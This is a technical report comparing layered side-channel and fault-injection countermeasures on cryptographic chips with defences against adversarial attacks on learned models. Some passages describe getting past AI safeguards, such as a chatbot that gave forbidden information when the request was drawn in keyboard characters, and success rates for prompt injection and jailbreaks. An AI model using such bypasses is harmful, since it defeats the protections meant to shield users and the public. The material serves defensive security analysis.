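# Defence in depth for machine learning, compared with masking, hiding and redundancy in cryptographic hardware

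## Two kinds of attack and the idea of defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several protections together, so that the system does not fail if one of them does. Designers of cryptographic chips, such as those in bank cards, rely on it heavily. Each chip holds a secret key that attackers try to extract with laboratory equipment, and designers combine different kinds of countermeasures because they do not trust any one of them to be enough on its own.

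Developers of machine learning systems have a problem that looks similar. A learned model can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on an input that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken a good number of them. Whether the chip designers' layering would protect a model too depends largely on what each group is defending and against whom. The two cases differ more in these respects than you would expect from their shared vocabulary.

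### A chip that gives away its key

An encryption chip takes a message and a secret key and outputs a scrambled message, the ciphertext. Even if the cipher is mathematically sound and the chip computes it correctly, the key may leak, because the current the chip draws depends on the data it handles.

*Side-channel analysis of cryptographic implementations* (Batina, 2023) gives a simple model of this dependence. A register, a small store inside the processor, holds one value and then receives another. The power this change consumes depends on how many bits flip, which is called the Hamming distance between the two values. Changing 1010 to 0101 flips all four bits and draws more power than changing 1010 to 1011, which flips one. If the new value came from a calculation with the key, anyone who measures the power learns a little about the key.

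Information that a device leaks in this way, through its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, is called a side channel. A trace is a measurement recorded during one run of the computation. One trace is seldom enough, because the signal is tiny and the measurement is noisy. Differential power analysis, which Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced to open research in 1998, therefore applies statistics to many traces, so that the noise averages out and the small dependence on the key remains. The attacker only observes the chip, which generally cannot detect the attack and continues to produce correct ciphertexts.

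Fault injection is more intrusive. The attacker physically disturbs the chip, for instance with a glitch in the power supply or with a laser, so that it computes wrongly. The difference between correct and faulty ciphertexts can then narrow down the key. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) repeatably turned single chosen bits from 0 to 1, though not from 1 to 0, as an ordinary 32-bit microcontroller read them from memory. They also point out that faults can defeat the PIN check on a smartcard, where the attacker targets a decision and need not learn any secret.

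### A model that fails on chosen inputs

A classifier is a function f, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a label to each input. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is below some small limit ε. Researchers measure this distance as the ordinary Euclidean distance, the largest change to any one pixel, or the number of pixels changed. The limit is meant to ensure that a person still sees the same thing in the altered image.

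The best-known image case involves road signs. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on signs, which caused a classifier to misread them. Attacks of this kind have led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs, though a human driver would still have recognised them as stop signs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the case in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

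Dumont and colleagues note that a random change to an input should not alter a well-trained network's prediction, but a deliberately chosen change often can. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they report that altering one well-chosen pixel fools a network about 30% of the time, and that altering at most ten pixels does so more than 95% of the time. In their own demonstration, flipping a single bit of one pixel made the network misclassify a deer as a cat, and flipping a single bit in another image made it misclassify a truck as a ship. A low error rate on ordinary or noisy photographs is therefore poor evidence of how a network will perform when an attacker searches for inputs it gets wrong.

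Language models need a looser definition, because text has no pixels to adjust slightly and a changed word is noticeable. NIST describes a chatbot that correctly refused a request containing a forbidden term in plain English, but gave the harmful information when the term was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests look nothing alike, but NIST puts the semantic distance between them at "precisely zero". The wrong output here is an answer that the developer meant the model to withhold. Preventing such answers is one reason developers place filters and classifiers, together called a safeguard stack, around a language model. Deciding which outputs are wrong also takes judgement, because people agree less about which answers are harmful than about what a stop sign is.

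### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst case. A black-box attacker can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the learned parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

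Black-box access varies between services. Some return only a label, while others return the model's score for every possible label, which is far more useful to an attacker. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, object that many attacks called black-box assume access to the scores, which a developer can simply withhold.

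An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack to suit it. NIST treats this as part of white-box knowledge, though an attacker may know that a service filters its inputs without having seen any of the model's parameters. When we evaluate a defence, whether the test attacks were adaptive matters more than whether they were white-box or black-box. NIST writes that the field has a history of publishing defences that researchers tested against rather weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. A high score means little if the defence has only faced attacks designed without knowledge of it.

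Hardware security researchers use the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" differently. For Batina, the grey-box adversary is an attacker in the wild who can take measurements near a real device. The white-box party is the security evaluator, who knows at least some of the algorithms and implementation details and tries every known attack. Neither starts with the key, because the attack aims to recover it. A white-box attacker on a model, by contrast, may have every parameter and still has to find an input that works. A claim of "white-box security" would therefore mean different things in the two fields.

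### Lines of defence

The phrase "defence in depth" came from the military by way of nuclear engineering. In *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes that the French and German armies of the First World War devised the strategy, using a deep system of trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, place the military idea only "early in history". Both may be right, since armies could well have layered their defences long before the practice had a name.

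During the Second World War, engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, spoke of "lines of defense". These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. According to Wellock, the phrase "defence in depth" apparently first appeared in 1958, again at Hanford, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors. Computer security uses the phrase too. It has never had one fixed meaning. Drouin and colleagues reviewed official documents dating back to the 1950s and found that authors adapted it to suit their purposes.

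Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, where four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to fail together than one engine is to fail alone, however carefully that one is built. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each engine fails independently on one voyage in a hundred. All four then fail together on one voyage in a hundred million. But if the engines share a fuel supply, and on one voyage in a thousand dirty fuel stops them all, the ship loses all power about once in a thousand voyages, a hundred thousand times as often. Drouin and colleagues accordingly recommend diversity as well as number, for example a diesel engine next to a nuclear steam engine, and they describe the layers in nuclear safety as independent. An attacker would deliberately look for a shared weakness like the fuel supply, rather than wait for it to fail by chance.

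The layers of defence on a cryptographic chip are called masking, hiding and redundancy. Masking splits a secret value into random shares, so that all the shares are needed to recover it. Hiding makes the secret's physical signal weaker or harder to locate by balancing power use, adding noise or randomising the order of operations. Redundancy computes or encodes something more than once, so that a mismatch reveals an error. Masking and hiding defend against side-channel attacks, and redundancy defends against injected faults.

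### The trouble with the word "mask"

In cryptographic hardware, masking is a countermeasure that splits a secret into shares, but in machine learning "gradient masking" is a flaw. A gradient shows how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and many attacks follow it to find an adversarial example. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient is uninformative, so these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist and can be found by other means. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found severe gradient masking in networks that store their numbers in very few bits to save memory, and concluded that this coarse rounding offers no robust protection. They use the term in its machine-learning sense, although their background is in the security of embedded chips.

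The term "random mask" has another meaning in machine learning, where it is usually a randomly drawn pattern that determines which pixels, or which parts of a network, to leave out on a given run. Ding and colleagues proposed using such a mask as a side-channel countermeasure. Their scheme, MACPruning, skips unimportant pixels at random while a network runs, so that an eavesdropper's traces no longer line up. In cryptographic terms, this effect makes it a form of hiding rather than masking. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) still recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted in a small network with this protection.

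### The two systems side by side

| | Cryptographic chip | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender protects | A secret key, the same in every run | The right output on every input within some limit |
| What the attacker controls | The messages; with fault injection, also the chip's physical conditions | The input |
| What the attacker observes | Ciphertexts and traces; with fault injection, faulty ciphertexts | Anything from a bare label to the whole model |
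| What counts as a break | Recovery of the key | A wrong output |

Every trace from a cryptographic chip leaks a little about the same key, so an attacker collects many traces, and designers can measure a countermeasure's strength by the number of traces an attacker needs. A model's decisions contain no such single secret to piece together. One input that works is already a break, however long the search for it took, and evaluators usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a given limit. A protection that makes the attacker's work take a thousand times longer is clearly worth having on a chip whose owner can change the key in the meantime. For a model, the value of such a protection depends on how long the search took without it.

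### The comparison in print

Much of the published work that joins the two fields is about protecting a model's secrets. Training is expensive, so companies want to keep the resulting weights (the learned numbers inside the network) secret, but a network running on a small chip leaks its weights through its power use, much as a cipher leaks its key. *BoMaNet* (2020) applies masking to an entire neural network. It prefers masking to hiding because hiding needs a near-perfect balance of power across the circuit, which is hard to achieve with chip design tools. Casalino and colleagues cite a series of masking and hiding schemes for networks, all of which require extra time, energy and hardware. In this work the weights take the place of the key and the rest of the analogy carries over fairly easily, but the defences don't change how the model behaves on hostile inputs.

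The two kinds of attack can be combined, though. Coqueret and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller running a neural network, recovered the scores that the device did not report, and used them to produce adversarial examples. The side channel gave them more information than a strict black-box attack would have. Dumont and colleagues connect adversarial examples to fault injection. An attacker with a laser can use adversarial examples that alter very few bits to identify which bits are worth targeting.

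Some papers use adversarial examples, normally a means of attack, to protect a chip. Since attackers now read traces with machine learning, İnci, Eisenbarth and Sunar (2018), in *DeepCloak*, argue that a defender can fool the attacker's classifier with adversarial noise much smaller than the random noise otherwise needed. *Defensive ML* (2023) reports a test in which an attacker tries to tell from power use which of ten programs is running. A random pattern added to the power signal protected against the simpler classifiers but leaked information to a stronger one. The paper calls this pattern a "mask", although it is a form of hiding. In another of the paper's tests, programs ran at about 92% of their normal speed under the learned defence, compared with 83% under a defence that padded activity to a constant level.

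The French group of Pierre-Alain Moëllic, Jean-Max Dutertre and Rémi Bernhard works on both kinds of attack. Moëllic coordinated PICTURE, a project on the security of neural networks in small devices, with 675,560 euros from the French National Research Agency (ANR). In his summary for ANR's *Physical and Intrinsic Security of Embedded Neural Networks*, he writes that researchers still handle algorithmic and physical threats "too separately". He planned to test countermeasures from cryptographic modules on neural networks and to combine physical countermeasures with defences against adversarial examples, which is close to the subject of this report. PICTURE ended on 31 July 2024. The papers it announced for 2023, on laser faults, skipped instructions and model theft, deal more with attacks than with layered defences.

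The same three researchers modelled a defence against adversarial examples on the honeypot, a decoy computer that network administrators set up for intruders. In *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) put an additional network in front of the one they wanted to protect and trained it to lure attackers into changes to the input that do not work on the protected network by itself. In one version, the defender runs the input through the protected network both with and without the addition and treats a disagreement as a sign of attack, which a chip designer would recognise as close to redundancy. The scheme assumes, however, that the attacker never sees the protected network.

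NIST draws the most direct contrast between the two fields. It says that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security, while widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and developers adopt defences because they appear to work. This slightly overstates the strength of cryptography, since most ciphers in daily use rest on the assumed difficulty of some computation and have no information-theoretic proof either. Masking does have roughly the kind of guarantee NIST has in mind. Batina defines a masking scheme as secure at order d if any d intermediate values inside the chip are independent of the secret, so an attacker who learns d of them learns nothing about the secret. She adds that on real processors, unintended interactions between these values can still leak information about the secret.

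## How masking, hiding and redundancy protect a chip, and when combining them works

To mask a secret bit x, a chip draws a random bit r and replaces x with two shares, r and x ⊕ r. Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The exclusive-or of the two shares cancels r and gives back x.

| Secret bit x | First share, r | Second share, x ⊕ r |
|---|---|---|
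| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each share is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half, whether x is 0 or 1, so an attacker who sees only one share learns nothing about x. Seeing both reveals x, because the shares are equal when x is 0 and different when x is 1.

With d shares, the chip draws d − 1 random bits and computes the last share as the exclusive-or of x and those bits. Any d − 1 of the shares are then independent and uniformly random, and only the full set determines x. Batina calls this masking of order d − 1. The chip draws new random bits for every run, so an attacker who averages the power used to process a single share over a million runs gets the same average whatever x is.

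### Computing on shares

The chip also has to encrypt with the masked key without ever recombining the shares. Some operations are easy. To flip a masked bit, the chip flips one of its shares, and to take the exclusive-or of two masked bits, it takes the exclusive-or of their corresponding shares. Multiplying two bits (the AND operation) is harder, because every share of one bit has to be multiplied by every share of the other.

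Mella (2025), in *Designing cryptographic algorithms with physical attack resistance in mind*, works through the smallest case. Split a into a₀ and a₁, and b into b₀ and b₁. Then

a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁.

Each of the four products is independent of a and b. But the first two add up to a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which is a₀b. If b is 0, this sum is always 0, and if b is 1, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attacker who measures it over many runs therefore learns b, even though the chip never rebuilt b from its shares. To prevent this, the designer adds a fresh random bit to the sum and the same bit to the other output share, so that it cancels when the shares are combined.

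Even then, the order of arrival matters because signals on a chip take different times to reach a gate. If the random bit arrives late, the unprotected sum exists for a moment and affects the power use. Domain-oriented masking uses a register to stop these brief false values, known as glitches, from spreading from one share to another.

Ishai, Sahai and Wagner's *Private Circuits* (2003) turned masking into a general construction with a security proof. It assumes an attacker who can put needles on up to t wires of the circuit, read them during a clock cycle, and choose different wires for the next run. The paper justifies the limit t by the price of the equipment, since a station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one. A circuit is private in this probing model if the attacker learns nothing new from the needles, meaning that a simulator, a program with no access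 to the wires inside, could produce everything the attacker sees.

In Ishai and colleagues' basic scheme, each bit becomes 2t + 1 shares, and each AND gate uses a fresh random bit for every pair of shares it combines. A circuit of n gates grows to a size proportional to nt². The scheme works for any circuit, and the designer needs to know only how much information might leak, not how. Ishai and colleagues wanted a proof because earlier masking schemes lacked one and other researchers had broken some of them. Something similar happened to defences in machine learning.

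A security proof for one masked gate does not automatically cover a circuit made of many. Suppose one part of a circuit masks a bit x with the random bit r, and another part masks a bit y with the same r to save on random numbers. Each part is safe alone, because x ⊕ r and y ⊕ r are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if a later gate XORs them, r cancels and a wire carries x ⊕ y unprotected. Few designers would make such an obvious mistake, but a subtler form of the problem can arise whenever two inputs of a gate are derived from the same shares.

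Designers therefore set extra conditions on how masked parts may be connected, and where necessary they refresh the shares by drawing new random bits and splitting the same value again. The scheme in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (Prouff and Rivain, 2013) refreshes the output of each linear step in the cipher, and also the input if a later step will use it again.

Masking makes a circuit larger. Mella reports the area of a hardware circuit for Xoodoo, a building block for ciphers, protected with domain-oriented masking. Compared with the unprotected circuit, the area is 3.41 times as large with two shares, 6.50 times with three, 10.55 times with four and 15.68 times with five. With d shares, a product of two bits expands into d² terms and a product of three bits into d³, so designers who expect to mask a cipher have good reason to build it from simple multiplications.

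A proof also guarantees little about the code that implements the scheme. In *Provable Secure Software Masking in the Real-World*, Beckers, Wouters and colleagues (2022) tested open-source software for AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, that used two-share masking and no hiding. They recovered keys with a first-order attack, which two-share masking should prevent. They also found software bugs and incorrectly configured random number generators. They do not dispute the theory behind the schemes, but a share is random only if the bit used to generate it is random.

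### Why masking needs noise

In the probing model, an attacker reads a few wires perfectly and sees nothing else, whereas an attacker who measures power gets a noisy view of the whole computation, including the shares. Without noise, splitting a secret into two shares would offer almost no protection against power measurement, because the attacker could read both shares and combine them. When there is moderate noise on each share, masking can turn it into much heavier noise on the secret.

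Suppose that the attacker, from one trace, guesses each of the d shares correctly with probability ½ + ε/2, and that the errors on different shares are independent. The attacker combines the guesses by exclusive-or, which gives the right secret bit whenever the number of wrong guesses is even. That happens with probability ½ + εᵈ/2. Masking therefore reduces the advantage over blind guessing from ε to εᵈ, and the number of traces needed to detect an advantage grows as one over its square. When noise is high, ε² is roughly proportional to one over the noise variance σ², so the number of traces grows roughly as (σ²)ᵈ.

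With a variance of 10 in suitable units, so that ε² is 1/10, the result is as follows.

| Shares | Chance of guessing the secret bit from one trace | Traces needed, in relative units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 10 |
| 2 | 55% | 100 |
| 3 | 52% | 1,000 |

Cryptographers call this noise amplification. In this example, each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by ten, while the circuit grows only with the square of the number of shares. By this rule, an extra share would not increase the attacker's work if the variance were 1, and the rule stops making sense for variances below 1.

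Independence is the other condition, and a chip can break it in ways that are not visible in the program. If a register holds r and then receives x ⊕ r, the bits that flip are exactly those where x is 1. The number of flipped bits (the Hamming distance) therefore depends on x, and so does the power use. A single measurement then leaks x, as though x were unmasked. This is one of the unintended interactions that Batina warns about.

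Suresh Chari, Charanjit Jutla, Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi gave the first analysis of masking with noise in 1999. They considered one bit split into d shares, each of which the attacker sees with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. As Prouff and Rivain restate the result, an attacker needs at least σ^(d + 4 log α / log σ) observations to succeed with probability α, which simplifies to α⁴σᵈ. This guaranteed minimum is much lower than the rule of thumb, because it uses the standard deviation where the rule uses the variance. For three shares and a variance of 10, σᵈ is about 32, not 1,000. The analysis also doesn't cover computing with the shares, which a chip has to do.

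Prouff and Rivain extended the guarantee to an entire cipher. They call a leak noisy if seeing it only slightly changes the probabilities of the underlying value, and they prove that the information leaked in one run shrinks exponentially with the number of shares. Their proof needs a component that refreshes the shares without leaking. In *Unifying Leakage Models*, Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014) object that this is a strong requirement for hardware, and that the proof doesn't cover attackers who choose the messages or combine the leak with the ciphertexts, as real attackers do.

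They remove these restrictions by showing that an attacker with noisy measurements learns no more than one who receives, for each intermediate value, either the exact value, with a small probability, or a blank. Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit has 1,000 such values and the second attacker receives each with probability one in a thousand. This attacker gets one value per run on average, and more than five in fewer than one run in a thousand. A circuit that is private against five needles is therefore almost always private against this attacker too, so the 2003 construction protects against noisy measurements without any leak-free part. The argument requires the noise to be independent from one elementary operation to the next, and the amount of noise needed depends on the number of shares.

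Researchers have since worked on how much noise is enough. Masure, Rioul and Standaert (2022), in *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound*, proved that the minimum number of traces an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the product of what the individual shares leak. This agrees with the rule of thumb, since each share leaks an amount roughly proportional to 1/σ². *t-Probing (In-)Security* is less encouraging, reporting that carrying a proof over from the probing model to real noise can require substantial extra noise that is difficult to achieve. This is a particular problem if the shares are not uniformly random, as increasingly happens in ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) gives tight bounds for devices with little noise, a case it describes as previously poorly understood.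 The gap mattered because cheap processors often have little noise.

### Hiding, and where the noise comes from

Hiding leaves the secret value unchanged and alters the signal the chip leaks. In balanced logic, one wire carries a bit and a partner wire carries its opposite, so exactly one of the two is at 1 whatever the bit. If the two wires were identical, the chip would draw the same current in both cases. Real wires are never perfectly identical, so the current still differs slightly, and an attacker with enough traces can detect the difference. Ishai and colleagues also point out that balanced logic, large capacitors and metal shielding each deal only with particular side channels, so the designer has to predict which ones an attacker will use.

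An attacker can reduce added noise by averaging traces. If the noise in one trace has variance σ², the noise in the average of n traces has variance σ²/n. Making the noise variance ten times larger therefore forces the attacker to collect only ten times as many traces. This may add little protection to an unmasked chip that the attacker can measure all night.

Masking makes the same amount of noise more protective. The attacker can't average the traces first, because the shares are different in every run and would average out along with the noise. The attacker has to combine the shares within each run, while the noise is still in them, and only then average across runs. By the rule in the previous section, a tenfold increase in noise variance then multiplies the number of traces needed by ten for every share, or by a thousand with three shares. Prouff and Rivain therefore treat hiding as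 a source of noise for masking. They point out that protection depends on the size of the useful signal relative to the random variation, so weakening the signal works as well as adding noise.

Shuffling, which means doing independent operations in a random order, has a similar effect in software. Loïc Masure (2024), in his lectures on side-channel analysis, calculates how much it helps against an attack based on correlation. If an operation may occur at any of t positions, the correlation at any one position falls by a factor of t, and the attacker needs t² times as many traces. With 16 positions, that is 256 times as many. However, an attacker who adds up the signal over all the positions needs only t times as many, or 16. Designers should plan with the smaller figure, and even that assumes the chip does not leak the order.

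*Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling* (Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, 2022) finds that adding shuffling to masked software helps more when random numbers take a lot of computation to generate and there are many independent operations to reorder. Without these conditions, the paper concludes, designers do best to use masking alone. Security engineers' common claim that side-channel countermeasures have to be combined to work well is therefore only partly true. The paper also shows that designers can improve the combination by shuffling individual shares instead of moving whole sets of shares together. Shuffling can amplify the physical noise a device already has, but without some minimum of that noise, neither masking nor shuffling is secure, even when they are combined.

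### Redundancy

The simplest check against injected faults is to repeat the computation and compare the results. The chip encrypts the message twice and releases the ciphertext only if both results agree, or it decrypts the ciphertext and checks that the original message comes back. The attacker then has no faulty ciphertext to compare with a correct one. Either check takes about twice the time or needs about twice the circuitry.

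Error-detecting codes take less work than repeating the whole computation, because they only add a few check bits to each value. The simplest code has one check bit, which records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The value 1010 has two 1s, so its check bit is 0. If a fault changes the value to 0010, the count becomes odd and no longer matches the check bit. But if a fault flips two bits and gives 0110, the count is still even and the check passes. Longer codes catch more error patterns, but every code misses some, and an attacker will look for those.

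Repetition can't detect a fault that affects both copies in the same way. If the chip misreads the message before the two computations begin, both will encrypt the wrong message and their results will match. Physical disturbances can have this effect too. Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2018), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, explain that clock and supply networks run across the whole chip, so an attacker who tampers with them has little control over where the fault occurs. This imprecision usually hinders the attacker, but when two identical copies sit side by side on the same clock and supply, one disturbance may cause the same fault in both. Running the copies one after the other helps against a short glitch, but an attacker can also keep the voltage too low or the clock too fast throughout both runs.

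A chip that detects a fault and withholds its output still reveals whether the fault took effect, and according to Yuce and colleagues, an attacker may be able to use that single bit of information. Redundancy can also weaken masking. If the second computation reuses the shares of the first, an eavesdropper gets two measurements of every share, and averaging them halves the noise variance. By the rule above, a chip with two shares then withstands only a quarter as many runs. Using fresh shares for the second computation avoids most of this loss but requires more random numbers.

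*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) extends the theory of masking to faults. It considers an attacker who can change the values on any number of wires anywhere in the circuit, whereas earlier work had to assume that some part stayed out of reach. It shows that protection against such an attacker is possible in principle. The protected circuits keep their internal state, meaning the key, secret. They do not guarantee a correct answer during tampering, but it is usually acceptable for a cryptographic chip to refuse to answer.

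### A public test of masking with shuffling

Most companies keep the countermeasures in their chips secret, so there are few good public tests of countermeasures in combination. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, made one possible by publishing a protected version of AES for a common 32-bit microcontroller and inviting researchers to study it. The software uses affine masking, which hides each byte x of the computation as (m ⊗ x) ⊕ a, where m is a random nonzero multiplier, a is a random byte, and ⊗ is a multiplication that keeps the result within one byte. It also shuffles the order of many operations. Schorn (2023), in *Machine Learning 104*, puts the time to encrypt one block at 30,000 to 50,000 clock cycles, which is 30 to 50 times the roughly 1,000 cycles of a version optimised for speed.

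In preliminary tests, ANSSI found no dependence between the power use and the data in up to 100,000 traces. The agency did not claim that the software would pass certification or was ready for commercial use. Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000 traces, although a reader could easily have taken ANSSI's figure to mean that an attack would need at least 100,000.

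Their equipment recorded about 35 traces a second, so 2,000 traces take about a minute. The preparation took longer, because they first spent about four hours recording 500,000 traces from a chip whose keys and random values they knew. A real attacker might not be able to do this. To check whether their measuring set-up explained the difference, they repeated the evaluation on traces that ANSSI had recorded, and needed about 5,000.

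The assumption about noise failed. At its clearest, the signal from the multiplier m was more than 200 times as strong as the noise, and Bronchain and Standaert could identify m from a single trace every time. Once m is known, affine masking is no better than ordinary masking with two shares. They could also identify the random order of one shuffled step in 98% of cases. Using this information reduced the number of traces they needed from about 20,000 to about 1,100. Both attacks also required a computer search through the most likely keys.

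The ratio between those two figures is about 18, which fits the theory quite well. The shuffled step had four possible positions, which makes the noise on each share about four times as large, so with two shares the number of traces should increase by a factor of 4², or 16. The two countermeasures therefore strengthened each other, as designers hope, as long as the order stayed secret. The strengths of the layers still multiply in such an evaluation, as Bronchain and Standaert explain, but the attacker tries to bring each factor as close to one as possible. Here the factor for the multiplier m was one from the start, and the factor for shuffling came close to one as well.

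They do not blame ANSSI's design. ANSSI had already reported the low noise, and they see no obvious remedy on similar processors apart from many more shares and as much extra noise as possible. They estimate that the same kind of masking would need 18 shares to withstand an attack using 2⁶⁴ traces. At 35 traces a second, recording that many would take about 17 billion years. But people choose these processors because they are cheap, and if the computation grows with the square of the number of shares, 18 shares need roughly 80 times as much as two.

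The preliminary assessment used general-purpose tests, but Bronchain and Standaert had read the code and knew which random values protected what, so they were adaptive attackers in the sense of the previous section. A neural network that had to learn from the traces without knowing the random values failed against the combined countermeasures. A network that used knowledge of the design did better than any of their other methods, reducing the attack to 900 traces followed by a search. They conclude that evaluators who lack the design can seriously overestimate a chip's security, and that publishing the software was therefore the right decision.

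Schorn has since reported recovering the key from even fewer traces of the ANSSI software, about 40 to 100, using a larger neural network. His result is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because he assumed a simplified scenario in which the attacker has full control of the device, and the chip ran slowly enough to give 25 measurements per clock cycle. It does illustrate a point from Masure's lectures, that testing a chip with the best known attacks measures only its current security, so the test has to be repeated when attacks improve. A proof does not go out of date in this way, though it may demand more protection than the chip needs. It also holds only for devices that meet its conditions, which this one did not because its noise was too low.

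A designer who cannot get more noise can instead limit how many useful traces the attacker collects. Mella gives the example of ISAP, an encryption method that derives a new key for each message, so the attacker can no longer average many traces of different messages under one key. The long-term key is still used to derive the new ones, so ISAP can feed in the public input one bit at a time, which leaves the attacker only two cases to observe at each step. This slows the derivation, and ISAP's designers compensate by using fewer rounds of scrambling in each step. Mella recommends combining countermeasures at different levels because none is completely secure.

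## The view that layering transfers to learned models

The case for layering defences in learned models is that no known defence protects a model against every attack. Model developers could combine imperfect defences, as chip designers do, until an attack needs more attempts, or more knowledge, than a real attacker has.

Suppose an input filter misses one in ten harmful requests, the model answers one in ten of those, and an output filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers. If these failures are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets a harmful answer. A single filter that reliable would be much harder to build, and a developer with several layers can replace one when someone finds a way past it.

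The value of an extra layer also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks, covers prompt injection, which it defines as giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7% per attempt. An extra layer that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts would then reduce the success rate over ten attempts from about half to about 7%, but it would make almost no difference to an attacker who could try a thousand times.

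Deployed services can limit an attacker's attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account that repeatedly breaks its rules. Bernhard and colleagues similarly note that query-only attacks on image classifiers need so many queries that the defender may become suspicious. On this view, testing against a white-box attacker with unlimited attempts is a poor guide to what a deployed system has to withstand.

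### A secret key for a classifier

The most literal way to apply cryptography to a model is to give it a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy proposed this in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), based on Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They object that the defender of a neural network usually has no information advantage over an attacker, who can learn everything the defender knows about the defence.

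In this scheme, the key selects one random reordering of the pixels, which the system applies to every image, both in training and before classification. The reordered images look like noise to a person, but the network can still learn which patterns go with which label because the order never changes. The attacker knows the network's architecture, the training data and the method of defence, and can see the label the system gives to any image. Without the key, though, the attacker can't calculate how a small change to a pixel will affect the output, and so has no gradient to follow.

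The test used adversarial examples made on ordinary networks of the same design. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the strongest attack gave the ordinary network an error rate of about 100%. The keyed network's error rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how the attack measured distance. On a similar set of clothing pictures, the keyed network got 12% to 13% of the attacked images wrong, hardly more than the 11.5% it got wrong without any attack. A cruder attack raised its error rates further, to 18% on digits and 27.5% on clothes. The key also increased errors on images that had not been attacked, from 1% to as much as 3% for digits and from 7.5% to 11.5% for clothes.

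The 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image can be arranged in about 2⁶⁴¹³ orders, while a common type of AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Taran and colleagues correctly conclude that guessing the order used as the key is practically infeasible. But an attacker on a classifier needs only an image that gets the wrong label, and the number of possible keys is a poor guide to how hard such an image is to find.

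They exclude white-box attackers, arguing that every secure algorithm depends on some secret. This is reasonable, since nobody expects a cipher to protect someone who has published the key. But a cipher also has to withstand attackers who choose the messages it encrypts and study the results. The 2018 experiments did not include the equivalent attack on a classifier, and attacks that work without gradients were left to future work.

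The scheme also assumes that the attacker can't see the reordered image inside the system, because anyone who could would easily find the key. On a small device, that image is the kind of internal value that can leak through power use, so a keyed classifier might need side-channel countermeasures of its own. The key is random, but unlike the shares in masking, it does not change with every run. It stays the same for as long as the model is in use, because the network can classify only images reordered the way they were in training.

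### Several keys, and keys for the output

Reordering the pixels separates neighbouring ones, which reduces accuracy because image classifiers depend heavily on local patterns such as edges. The loss is small for digits but large for photographs. To try to recover the lost accuracy, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) runs up to 25 classifiers side by side, each with its own key, and adds up their scores. An attacker then has to mislead enough of them to change the total.

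With 25 keys instead of one, the error rate on attacked digits fell from between 9% and 14% to about 4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from about 48% to 39%. The system also got 39% of the ordinary photographs wrong, so the attack added almost no errors. A network without a key got only 21% of the ordinary photographs wrong, so the defence nearly doubled the number of mistakes on them. The group then tried a secret change to the image's frequency components, which disturbs local patterns less, but the results were about the same when they applied it to the whole image.

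Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, put the secret at the network's output. They gave each label a random string of bits and trained the network to output that string. If the output matches none of the strings, the system rejects the image. This resembles the error-detecting codes on a chip, except that the code is secret. With seven-bit strings and ten labels, for example, only ten of the 128 possible outputs are valid.

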